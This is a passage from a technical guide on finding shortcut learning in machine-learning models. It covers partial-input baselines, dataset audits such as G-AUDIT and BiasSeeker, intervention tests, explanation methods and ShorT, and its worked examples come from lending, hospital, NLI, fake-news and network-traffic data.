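| Outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7–30 days |

In the first two models, calibration clearly worsened within six months while the AUC barely moved. The scan model fits this pattern less well because its AUC had already fallen by 0.03. A team that watches only one of these measures could therefore miss an early warning.

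### When outcomes arrive late

Kopanitsa found that worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and data delays than with changes in patients' age and other demographics. Missing inputs and delays are visible as soon as the model runs, and the result supports using them to decide where to look first. It does not show that they caused the decline, because each model had only two years of monthly figures at most, and many things at a hospital drift together over that time. The reversed triage scale would not have affected either signal.

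When outcomes take months to appear, the groups being compared need to have had equal time to develop them. Hardly any of last month's borrowers have had time to default, so a lender cannot compare their default rate with that of borrowers from three years ago. The lender could instead compare the share of borrowers in each group who missed a payment within 60 days. This is faster than waiting for defaults, provided that early missed payments are still as closely related to default as they used to be.

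The model's influence on outcomes complicates these comparisons. If doctors treat patients earlier because the model forecasts a high risk, fewer of those patients will deteriorate, and a useful model will seem to overestimate risk. Recording which patients received extra treatment because of the model makes this effect easier to recognise.

Checking the meaning of a field directly avoids the wait for outcomes. The hospital could ask a second nurse to assess 50 patients each month, using the scale as it was defined when the model was trained, without seeing the recorded code. After the reversal, the second nurse would give a 1 to most patients with a recorded 5, which would reveal the fault before any outcomes were known. For a field that comes from software, someone can trace a few dozen values back to the original document or measurement. Either check takes staff time every month, so it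 is most worthwhile for the few fields where a change would do the most damage.

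## Auditing a dataset with models that see only the suspect information

A team can also look for shortcuts before training its main model. It trains a separate model on only the suspect part of the data, such as the missing-value indicators or the source of each record, and measures how well that model predicts the label. Researchers call this a partial-input baseline. If the suspect part should contain no information about the label, a score clearly above chance needs an explanation.

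### Origin in language inference

The method became common in research on natural language inference. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a premise about dogs running through a field, but it could be true given a different premise.

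For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. It picked the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which has more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for guessing the most common label.

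The clues came from how paid workers wrote the sentences. They read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To produce a contradiction quickly, they often used "nobody" or "no", or described someone as sleeping. For an implied sentence, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a neutral sentence, they added a reason or purpose, which made it longer. Nobody could have found the fault by reading examples one at a time, because each sentence was acceptable on its own and the fault was in how often each kind of sentence occurred with each label.

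In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a model that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets. It did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one of those six, it was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the best published result using both the premise and the hypothesis. On the other four datasets, it did no better than guessing the most common label.

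Text written by language models has similar clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI scored 88% on examples written by GPT-4 and 72% on SNLI itself. Researchers still use the method, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

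### Building a baseline for a table

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the procedure in four steps.

1. Decide which part of the input to keep.
2. Remove everything else from the training and test rows.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training rows.
4. Score it on the reduced test rows.

The audit requires training a new model on only the suspect information, because blanking most of an existing model's columns gives it inputs unlike any it was trained on. Boosted trees are a sensible choice for tables, since a linear model can miss a placeholder code that falls in the middle of a column's range of values.

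The loan model that used only the code −1 was a baseline of this kind, with an AUC of 0.679. To decide whether such a score could be chance, the lender can use the standard error of the AUC for a model with no skill. With n₁ defaulters and n₀ other borrowers in the test set, this is about

√[(n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 · n₁ · n₀)]

With 320 defaulters and 1,680 others, the standard error of the AUC under random guessing is 0.018. An AUC of up to about 0.535 could therefore easily be chance, but 0.679 could not. Retraining with shuffled labels gives a similar check and also catches mistakes in the test procedure.

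| Columns kept | Possible fault behind a high score | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missing-value indicators | Placeholders that depend on recording habits | Doctors test patients who look ill |
| Source and date | Positive and negative cases from different places or periods | Some hospitals treat sicker patients |
| Row or record number | A file sorted by outcome, or numbers assigned after it | Numbers that follow the date, when the outcome rate really changed |
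| Number of copies of the row | One outcome duplicated more than the other | Real events that repeat |

The first baseline uses only the missing-value indicators. If the table has several codes for missing values, as FICO's does, each code gets its own indicator.

A baseline trained only on source and date works best with a random split, because a time-ordered split has no training rows from the test months. The baseline is meant to show whether the date reveals the label within the existing table, not to estimate future performance.

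Row numbers are worth testing on their own because analysts often build a table by appending a file of negative cases to a file of positive ones. If nobody shuffles the rows before numbering them, a decision tree can separate the labels with one threshold on the row number. If customer numbers recur, training a model on them alone, as categories, shows how much a model could gain by recognising individuals.

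In KDD Cup 99, the number of copies would be informative, because attacks repeat far more often than normal connections.

### The ISOT fake-news corpus

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) combines a partial-input baseline with several other tests to investigate what models' scores on the ISOT corpus depend on. The corpus contains 21,417 real news articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published models often score above 0.98 on it. The paper is a single-author preprint from September 2026 and comes with its code.

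Most of the tests used linear models based on weighted counts of words and word pairs. F1 again combines precision and recall, here for detecting fake articles. Average precision averages precision over all the cut-offs in a model's ranking, so it doesn't require choosing one.

| Test | Result | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shuffled | AUC 0.497 | Errors in the test procedure |
| Subject field only | F1 1.000 | Metadata |
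| Title and body | F1 0.9935 | The starting point for the next three rows |
| Duplicates removed | F1 0.9865 | Credit for memorised copies |
| Agency name removed | F1 0.9886 | The source tag |
| Both removed | F1 0.9814 | What remains without these two clues |
| Later articles | Average precision 0.9964 | Change over time |
| New topics | Average precision 0.9475 | Dependence on topic and publication |
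| Another corpus | AUC 0.54–0.57 | Dependence on this corpus as a whole |

Real articles had only the subjects "politicsNews" and "worldnews", while fake articles had six others, so a model that includes the subject field can get a perfect score without any article text.

Removing other obvious clues made little difference. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of real articles and 0.04% of fake ones. There were also 6,251 duplicate articles, nearly all of them fake, and 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training set. Yet removing the name and the duplicates lowered F1 by only 1.21 points. (Verma's abstract attributes this drop to removing metadata as well, but the starting score of 0.9935 already excluded the subject field.)

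The model did not depend on a few telltale words, since F1 was still 0.926 after Verma deleted the 1,000 single words with the largest weights. Training on 543 articles, or 2% of the training set, gave an F1 of 0.933. The strongest clues included "said" and the names of weekdays for real articles, and "video" and "featured" for fake ones. These words reflect the habits of a news agency and of websites, and have little to do with whether a story is true.

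The test on later articles did not reveal this problem because the publishers kept the same habits. For the test on new topics, Verma trained on political news from Reuters and three subjects from the fake articles, then tested on world news and the other three subjects from the fake articles. The best linear model's average precision fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, and its F1 from 0.9905 to 0.8067.

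Most of the fall in F1 came from a change in the mix of articles. Fake articles made up 46.1% of the random test set but only 11.9% of the new topics. The published figures imply that the model flagged 95.0% of the fake articles on new topics and wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the real ones. If 46.1% of the articles had been fake, its precision would have been

0.461 × 0.950 / (0.461 × 0.950 + 0.539 × 0.055) = 0.94

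and its F1 also about 0.94. With only 11.9% fake, the same error rates give a precision of 0.70. Verma reached the same F1 by resampling the articles.

The paper treats the 5.2-point fall in average precision entirely as a loss of ranking ability. This probably overstates the loss, because average precision also tends to fall when positive cases become rarer. AUC, which does not depend on the share of positive cases, fell by less, from 0.9995 to 0.9872. The new topics did make the ranking worse, since the test on later articles had almost the same share of fake articles (11.3%) but an average precision of 0.9964.

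DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, is more powerful than the linear model but did worse on the new topics. Its F1 fell from 0.9993 on the random split to 0.259 on the new topics, because it labelled nearly everything fake. Its average precision on the new topics was 0.871, and all five random seeds scored below the linear model on this measure. The validation articles came from the training topics, so the validation F1 was 0.9995 and the usual way of choosing a model did not reveal the failure.

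In the final test, the models trained on ISOT classified 1,267 short political statements from LIAR, a dataset of statements fact-checked by PolitiFact. Their AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, and every model was less accurate than simply labeling every statement true. ISOT's articles average about 415 words and LIAR's statements 18, so the difference in length may explain part of the poor performance. The subject-field result is the most secure finding in the audit, because anyone can confirm it by listing the subjects for each label.

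### Linking an attribute to the label and to the data

A suspect attribute may not be an obvious column in the table. For instance, developers may fill every gap with an estimate and delete the columns that marked the gaps, while other columns still reveal which values were missing. G-AUDIT, a method from *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), therefore measures two things for each attribute.

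The first is utility, or how much the attribute A reveals about the label Y. This is the mutual information between them:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of uncertainty, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once A is known. In the loan example, H(Y) is 0.440, the log loss of the constant forecast, and H(Y | A) is 0.395, the log loss of the forecast based on the code. The utility is the difference, 0.045. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust their figures for the association expected by chance.

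The other quantity is detectability, or how well a model can recover the attribute A from the data X that the main model will receive. It is measured as the mutual information between the true values of A and the values that models predict from X under cross-validation. An attribute with high utility but no detectability is harmless because the main model cannot use it.

A model might guess the attribute by guessing the label first. If patients with a disease come mostly from one clinic, a model can guess the clinic from signs of the disease in X, even if X contains nothing else about the clinic. When the label influences the data, as a disease influences measurements, Drenkow and colleagues train a separate model for each value of the label. They do not do this when the data influence the label, because selecting by outcome can create false associations. For example, if injury and disease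 both cause deaths, patients who died without an injury are more likely to have had a disease, even if the two are otherwise unrelated.

The tabular test used 34,386 records and 40 features from the Boston intensive-care data to predict death. A large proportion of the most detectable attributes indicated missing values. A missing temperature was easy to detect because the table stored it as a negative number. Ventilator use and several drugs, including dopamine, were also highly detectable.

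To express the risk as a loss of AUC, they added an artificial column that copied the label, then reversed its value in some rows to match the utility of a real attribute. They trained a model and tested it on rows where the column was always the opposite of the label. For some attributes in the table, AUC fell by about 0.2 in this worst case. The drop in practice would probably be smaller, since few real attributes would reverse their relation to the label in every row. The estimate also assumes that the attribute is fully detectable.

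Utility and detectability do not separate shortcuts from legitimate signals. Doctors put seriously ill patients on ventilators, so a model that predicts death from ventilator use may be working as intended. Drenkow and colleagues leave this judgement to people who know the field. Detectability is also less informative when the attribute is itself a column, because the main model can read it directly. It is more useful for checking an encoding. A developer who fills gaps with random draws could train a model to predict the old missing-value indicators from the filled table, and a high score would show that other columns still reveal the gaps.

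### Shortcuts in encrypted network traffic

Network data have hundreds of fields, too many for an expert to examine each one. Encryption hides the traffic's content, so models classify it from timing and packet headers (the technical information sent with each piece of data). *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces BiasSeeker, a tool used to find suspect fields in 19 public datasets. The tasks were to identify applications, malicious software and the type of traffic sent through VPNs, which route a user's traffic through another server.

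BiasSeeker extracts the fields from each packet, converts them to numbers and ranks them by adjusted mutual information with the label:

AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max[H(field), H(label)] − E[I])

Here I is the ordinary mutual information and E[I] is its expected value if the labels were shuffled. Without this adjustment, a field with a different value in almost every packet would seem to predict the label, since each value occurs with only one label. An AMI near 0 means that the field and the label are no more associated than expected by chance, and an AMI of 1 means that each determines the other.

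Wang and colleagues then used their knowledge of networks to sort the highest-ranked fields. Internet addresses, port numbers and server names may reveal the label directly, because researchers often use them to label the traffic. Timestamps and sequence numbers start from a value specific to the computer or session, so only the differences between packets describe the traffic. Replacing absolute timestamps with relative ones lowered the AMI most in the malware datasets, which suggests that the absolute values identified particular recordings.

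Other fields depend on network conditions. The window size, for example, is the amount of data the receiver can accept. Wang and colleagues compared the same applications on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured how much each field's distribution differed between the two networks with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. It was 2.36 for window size, 0.53 for control flags and 0.06 for the length of the data. A model that relies on window size may therefore fail when the connection gets worse.

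They also replaced suspect fields with zeros and compared the accuracy of a decision tree and NetMamba, a pretrained neural network. The table shows the results for addresses and ports.

| Dataset | Network, all fields | Network, zeros | Tree, all fields | Tree, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossNet2021 | 94.7% | 92.1% | 89.4% | 87.9% |
| CSTNET-TLS1.3 | 98.9% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 95.6% |
| ISCXVPN2016 | 88.5% | 83.1% | 91.3% | 85.9% |
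| SurfsharkVPN | 96.2% | 94.1% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | 98.0% | 96.6% | 98.1% | 96.5% |
| Ransomware | 39.1% | 28.7% | 38.1% | 27.2% |

Accuracy fell in every case, and fell most on the ransomware data. The paper claims equally consistent drops for server names, but its figures are mixed. On SurfsharkVPN, for example, zeroing the server name raised NetMamba's accuracy from 96.2% to 97.8%. That dataset had only about 150 test cases in each of three repetitions, so a difference of one or two points could be due to chance.

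All these accuracies come from test traffic in the same dataset as the training traffic. They measure how much a field contributes in that dataset, but do not show that a model without the field would do better on another network. Wang and colleagues also warn against deleting every suspect field. A server name may be useful for identifying an application but unreliable for detecting malware, because malware makers can change it.

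### A high score does not prove reliance

A partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut is available, but a model trained on all the columns may use it heavily, a little or not at all. NetMamba and the tree had the same information available in the SurfsharkVPN data, but when Wang and colleagues zeroed the sequence and acknowledgement numbers, NetMamba's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 85.7% and the tree's only from 96.6% to 95.2%.

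Researchers in language inference disagreed about how much to conclude from such audits. Gururangan and colleagues divided SNLI's test examples by whether their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled them correctly. One leading model that received both sentences scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on clues in the hypothesis. But the remaining examples may simply be harder, and 72.7% is far better than guessing among three labels.

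Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether models ignore the context. They took examples that a model could solve without the context, then edited the context so that the correct label changed. For instance, they moved a girl and her ox from a green field to the Sahara, making the hypothesis that she was riding in a desert true. A model that ignored the context would keep its old answer and be wrong.

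The model trained on the full input was right on about three-quarters of 600 edited examples, but on only 42% of those where the edit changed a neutral example into an implied one. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", because a high score leaves open whether the full model uses the clues. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some full-input models still rely on the clues. Finding out whether a particular loan or hospital model does so therefore requires altering that model's inputs.

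### A low score does not clear the data

Feng and colleagues showed how a trivial clue can escape every partial-input baseline. They added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the combination gave away the label:

| Word in premise | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | implied | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | implied | neutral |
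| E | neutral | contradiction | implied |

Each word occurs equally often with all three labels, so neither half of the input predicts the label on its own. A model that receives both halves can still label every example correctly without understanding any of the sentences.

Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real SNLI data. A hypothesis-only model was right 70.1% of the time. Adding just the last noun of the premise, such as "camera", raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the examples the first model had missed. A person could seldom work out the answer from that noun, so they regard the gain as another artifact.

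The same thing can happen with placeholders. Suppose two hospitals each contribute 1,000 patients and both record a missing lactate value as −1. In hospital North, −1 means that a doctor saw no need for the test, while in hospital South it often means that staff moved a very ill patient before taking blood.

| Lactate field | Patients in each hospital | Intensive care, North | Intensive care, South | Both hospitals |
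|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 500 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Measured | 500 | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A baseline given only the missing-value indicator has an AUC of 0.5, as does one given only the hospital's name. A baseline given both has an AUC of 0.656. The utility measure in G-AUDIT would be zero for either attribute by itself. The missing-value indicator is associated with the label only within each hospital, which makes this example an exception to Wang and colleagues' argument that any field a model exploits must have some association with the label and should therefore appear in their ranking.

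A baseline can also miss a shortcut because its model is too weak. Poliak and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model on SICK, another language-inference dataset, and it did no better than always choosing the most common label. Yet Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple features, including the presence of negation, were highly predictive on SICK.

A dataset built to defeat such baselines can still contain shortcuts. SWAG, a collection of multiple-choice questions about what happens next, uses wrong answers selected to fool a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers. Feng and colleagues point out that BERT, a stronger model given the full input, then solved it easily. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models do poorly on its examples, which is evidence against clues in the hypothesis alone but not against clues that depend on both sentences.

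Testing every combination of columns soon becomes impractical, since 40 columns already make 780 pairs. A hospital could start by pairing each missing-value indicator with the record's source and date, because staff at different places and times are likely to use the same code for different reasons.

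## Testing what a trained model relies on

A developer can test whether a trained model uses a shortcut by changing the suspect value in its input rows and seeing how much the predictions shift. The size of the shift measures how much the model relies on that value. The test doesn't require new outcome data or access to the model's internals, so it works for boosted trees as well as neural networks.

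### Changing the suspect value

Suppose the lender has replaced its one-column model with boosted trees that also use occupation, housing, age and loan size. The income field still holds −1 when an applicant gave no proof of income.

1. Take the test rows that hold the suspect value. Here there are 400.
2. For each one, find similar rows with a recorded income, such as the 50 closest matches on the other columns.
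3. Replace −1 with an income drawn at random from those matches, and leave the other columns alone.
4. Run both versions of the row through the same model. Use about 20 draws per row, so that no single draw matters much.
5. Average the differences between the two predictions.

In this invented case, the mean prediction falls from 0.40 to 0.12, so 28 of the 40 percentage points depend on the code. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 across the 400 rows, the standard error of their mean is 0.10/√400 = 0.005, which is too small for chance to explain the fall.

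The lender can also run the test in reverse by putting −1 into rows that have a recorded income. If the mean prediction for those borrowers rises from 0.10 to 0.37, the code raises the forecast for almost anyone who receives it. The software failure did this to real applicants, and the lender could have discovered the problem beforehand. As a control, the lender can swap recorded incomes for others from similar rows. If this also moves the predictions a lot, the replacement procedure itself causes part of the effect.

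The prediction of 0.12 may not be right. In the old records, 40% of the borrowers with −1 defaulted, so the original forecast was accurate as long as the code kept its meaning.

A model can also rely on a placeholder even if replacing it leaves the average prediction unchanged. In the earlier example of two hospitals, −1 was associated with low-risk patients in one and high-risk patients in the other. An accurate model predicts 10% for the first group and 30% for the second. Replacing −1 with a measured lactate raises the first prediction by 20 points and lowers the second by 20, so the mean change is zero. The mean absolute change is 20 points, and developers should look at both figures.

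The matched rows may differ from the suspect ones in ways the table doesn't record. For example, applicants without proof of income may earn less than others of the same age and occupation. If so, the drawn incomes are too high, and the measured effect of the code includes part of the effect of low income. Repeating the test with only the lowest quarter of the matched incomes shows how much this matters. Sometimes the table has no suitable values to draw, as in the pneumonia records, where staff wrote down only abnormal heart rates.

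### Unrealistic rows

Permutation importance is a quicker version of the same idea. A program shuffles one column among the test rows and measures how much the model's score drops. The lender's first model used only the code. Shuffling that column gives −1 to a random 20% of borrowers, as the software failure did, and the AUC falls from 0.679 to 0.5.

In a model with more columns, shuffling creates rows that could not exist, such as a student with a surgeon's income. The training data contained nothing like them, so the model's predictions depend on how it extrapolates. A large drop in performance may reflect the model's behaviour on these impossible rows rather than its reliance on the column in real ones. Drawing values from similar rows reduces this problem unless several columns record the same gap.

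Suppose the lender's data also includes a payslip date, which is blank whenever income is −1. The three models below make identical predictions for every real applicant. The table shows what each predicts for an applicant without proof of income after the test fills in one or both fields.

| The model predicts 40%, instead of 10%, when | Income filled | Payslip date filled | Both filled |
|---|---|---|---|
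| Income is −1 | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Either field is missing | 40% | 40% | 10% |
| Both fields are missing | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Testing one column at a time would fail to detect any reliance on missing paperwork in the second model, although it relies on it as much as the other models do. Fields that normally go missing together therefore need to be changed together.

Another common check is to delete the field, retrain and compare scores. This shows whether the developers need the field, but not whether the existing model uses it. If the lender deletes income and retrains, the new model can detect the same gap from the payslip date, and its score may hardly change. The lender might conclude that the income code never mattered, even if the old model depended on it entirely. A fall in the score is also ambiguous, because deleting the column removes the real incomes along with the code. Retraining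 also uses a new random seed, so the comparison needs several runs of each version.

### From a pattern in the data to its use by a model

An intervention test requires a suspected shortcut. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated both finding and testing suspected shortcuts in text classifiers. Its main task was natural language inference, using MultiNLI.

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that is true or false for any example.
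2. A program discards faulty and repeated proposals, which reduced 625 candidates to 172. It keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data, and selects the ten with the highest scores.
3. Another language model rewrites examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a third language model checks the meaning.
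4. The program compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit.

The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. BERT and RoBERTa are pretrained language models, and RoBERTa is newer and generally stronger. The drops in probability appear to be for BERT, since RoBERTa's were under three points for the patterns that only BERT used.

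| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Fall in probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | implied | 3.49 | 15.0 points | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | both |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | both |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | BERT |
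| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | neither |

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and the results were the same for all three random seeds. Both models learned from the same data, so auditing the data alone could not have revealed the difference.

Ravuru and Srivastava are right that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it, but the last row, which they take as evidence, is a weak example. Its 7.4-point fall is larger than the 6.7-point fall that passed the test one row above. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so there may have been too few edited examples for a clear result.

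The team also tested 13 patterns in film reviews, such as the presence of "superb" or "stupid", and confirmed none, with average changes below one point. But an edit that removes "superb" and keeps the praise has to express it another way, so the prediction should stay about the same even if the model had been using the word. In online comments labelled as toxic or not, the team confirmed all ten patterns for both models. Removing insults such as "idiot", one of the ten patterns, lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by about 67 points in one run. Insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so even when the test establishes reliance, people still have to decide whether it is a shortcut.

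Text is harder to edit cleanly than a table, where a lender can change one field and leave all the others exactly as they were. When several patterns occurred in the same example, the language model removed them together, so part of the drop attributed to one pattern may be due to another. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

### What explanations reveal and miss

Explanation methods show which parts of an input influenced a prediction, often as a heatmap over an image. They are appealing because nobody has to name a suspected shortcut first. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether they can reveal a shortcut that the examiner does not already suspect.

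In one study, researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. In some training sets, one class always had a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check what a network had learned, they added that feature to images the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the marked class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% switched and normal if fewer than 10% did.

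The next table shows how closely four kinds of heatmap match an ideal one that marks only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. All the images contained the tag, but only half the networks used it.

| Method | Hands, tag used | Hands, tag ignored | Dogs, tag used | Dogs, tag ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
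| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but also when the network did not. For dogs, the two cases were almost indistinguishable. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the examiners knew to look for it.

An examiner who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without it. On untagged hand X-rays, heatmaps from spurious and normal networks had similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. The heatmaps therefore differed, but two networks trained in the same way also produce somewhat different heatmaps, and a heatmap of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag.

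The study of 200 users is better evidence. The users rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and some had been told about possible shortcuts.

| What the users saw | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
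| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

By median rating, heatmaps made users more cautious about the spurious model, but only users who had been told about the shortcut and could see concept scores rejected it. TCAV can score a concept only if somebody thinks of it first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this.

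A network's explanations may change little even when it learns a simple shortcut. In *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts*, Müller, Burgert and colleagues (2023) gave each class of training images its own specks of dust, colour shift, lens effect or faint sensor pattern. They measured how much the explanations of a network trained on these images differed from those of a network trained on clean images. The control row compares two networks both trained on clean images.

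| Added to the COVID-19 X-rays | Accuracy | Difference in SmoothGrad | Difference in integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 93.7% | 7.5 ± 2.3 | 24.8 ± 7.8 |
| Dust | 35.8% | 9.1 ± 2.4 | 24.4 ± 7.8 |
| Colour shift | 34.1% | 8.4 ± 2.4 | 24.9 ± 7.8 |
| Lens effect | 35.0% | 8.1 ± 2.3 | 25.0 ± 7.7 |
| Sensor pattern | 33.7% | 15.9 ± 1.9 | 40.2 ± 9.7 |

All four shortcuts reduced the network to little better than guessing among the three classes. But only the sensor pattern clearly changed the explanations more than ordinary retraining did. It also stood out with one of the two other methods tested. According to the paper's abstract, even simple shortcuts are difficult to detect in this way, but according to its conclusion, explanations can indicate them. The results for the sensor pattern support the conclusion, while those for the colour shift and the lens effect support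 the abstract. The comparison also needs a clean network, which a developer who hadn't noticed the fault would not have.

Müller and colleagues wanted to use such faults to stop others from training models on a website's pictures. The website could add a sensor pattern to each picture. In a test with photographs of used cars, adding the pattern cut a network's accuracy from 94.8% to 15.2%.

### When explanations succeed

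Explanations have also exposed real shortcuts. In a well-known case, heatmaps showed that a model identified horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes SpRAy, which groups thousands of heatmaps by similarity so that a person can inspect each group instead of each image.

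Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, had similar success with sound. They trained models to recognise one sound, such as applause, from clips that always contained a second, such as laughter. For each prediction, their program found the tenths of a second that mattered most and silenced the rest. Six audio models described what remained, and a language model searched the descriptions for concepts that recurred across 30 clips. They counted a concept if at least three of the six sets of descriptions supported it.

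Four of the five models had learned the second sound as a shortcut. The model for liquids, for example, had a recall of 0.847 on clips with women speaking and 0.579 on clips without. The method clearly identified three of the four shortcuts, and none of these appeared among the concepts for models trained without the second sound. For birds and wind, it gave only a "continuous sound".

This task was easier than the one in the 2022 study because laughter is easier to name than a slight blur, the clips contained the shortcut, the method pooled many clips before anyone drew a conclusion, and clean models were available for comparison. Even so, the descriptions of the clean applause model included "beep" and "explosion". Bolaños and colleagues think the beeps were fragments of music cut short by the silencing, so unrealistic inputs can mislead explanations as well.

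These studies used images and sound, so their error rates may not apply to tables. A placeholder of −1 for income is closer to the laughter, because it is easy to name once someone sees it. The reversed triage scale is closer to the colour shift, because an explanation would show that the model relies on triage, which a doctor would expect of a good model.

### Varying how strongly a model encodes an attribute

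Some attributes are not stored in an overwritable field. For example, a network can estimate a patient's age from a chest X-ray, and age is also a risk factor for many diseases. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) therefore altered the network rather than the images. Under their method, ShorT, an attribute acts as a shortcut if it makes error rates less equal between patients without considerably improving performance.

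1. Give the network two outputs, one for the disease and one for age, which share most of its layers.
2. Multiply the training signal from the age output by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the shared layers to encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushes them to discard it. Brown's team used 25 factors with five random seeds each, which gave 125 networks.
3. Freeze each network's shared layers and train a linear model to predict age from them. A larger error means that the network encodes less about age.
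4. Measure how the network's true-positive and false-positive rates for the disease change with age.
5. Check whether networks that encode less about age have more equal error rates.

Step 4 was to fit a logistic curve against age for each of the two rates and average the absolute slopes. If the average is s, performance changes by a factor of about e^(10s) per decade of age. An s of 0.01 means a change of 10.5% per decade.

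The task in the main experiment was to predict effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The team removed some patients from the training data to weaken or strengthen the link between effusion and age.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | about 0 years | 0.116 | 0.218 |
| Original | 3.1 years | −0.224 | 0.016 |
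| Biased | 11.2 years | −0.668 | below 0.001 |

A negative correlation means that error rates were more equal in networks with less information about age. The method found no shortcut where the researchers had removed the link, and a strong one where they had exaggerated it. Training on the biased data also gave a slightly higher average AUC than training on the original data (0.901 against 0.882), so anyone choosing a training set by AUC would have picked the worst one.

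The amount of age information in a network was, by itself, a poor guide to whether the network relied on age. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and by 47% for those trained on biased data. Similarly, if a developer can tell from a network's inner layers which values were missing, that alone doesn't show that the network relies on this information.

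In a second set of X-rays, errors in detecting an enlarged heart were more unequal when the network encoded race better (correlation 0.469). Some versions had more equal errors and performed as well as the original network. For acne, which is much more common in younger patients, Brown and colleagues found unequal errors but no significant link to age encoding (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075). This is weak evidence against a shortcut, because the correlation is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, and across a full set of 125 networks it would have had a p-value just under 0.05.

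A hospital with a neural network could use the same design with "lactate missing" as the attribute and compare error rates between patients with and without the test. Boosted trees have no shared layers to adjust, but Brown's team mentions resampling and reweighting the training data as other ways to vary the encoding. ShorT tests a training method rather than a finished model, so the hospital would still need an intervention test on the model it plans to use.

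### Measuring a detector's errors

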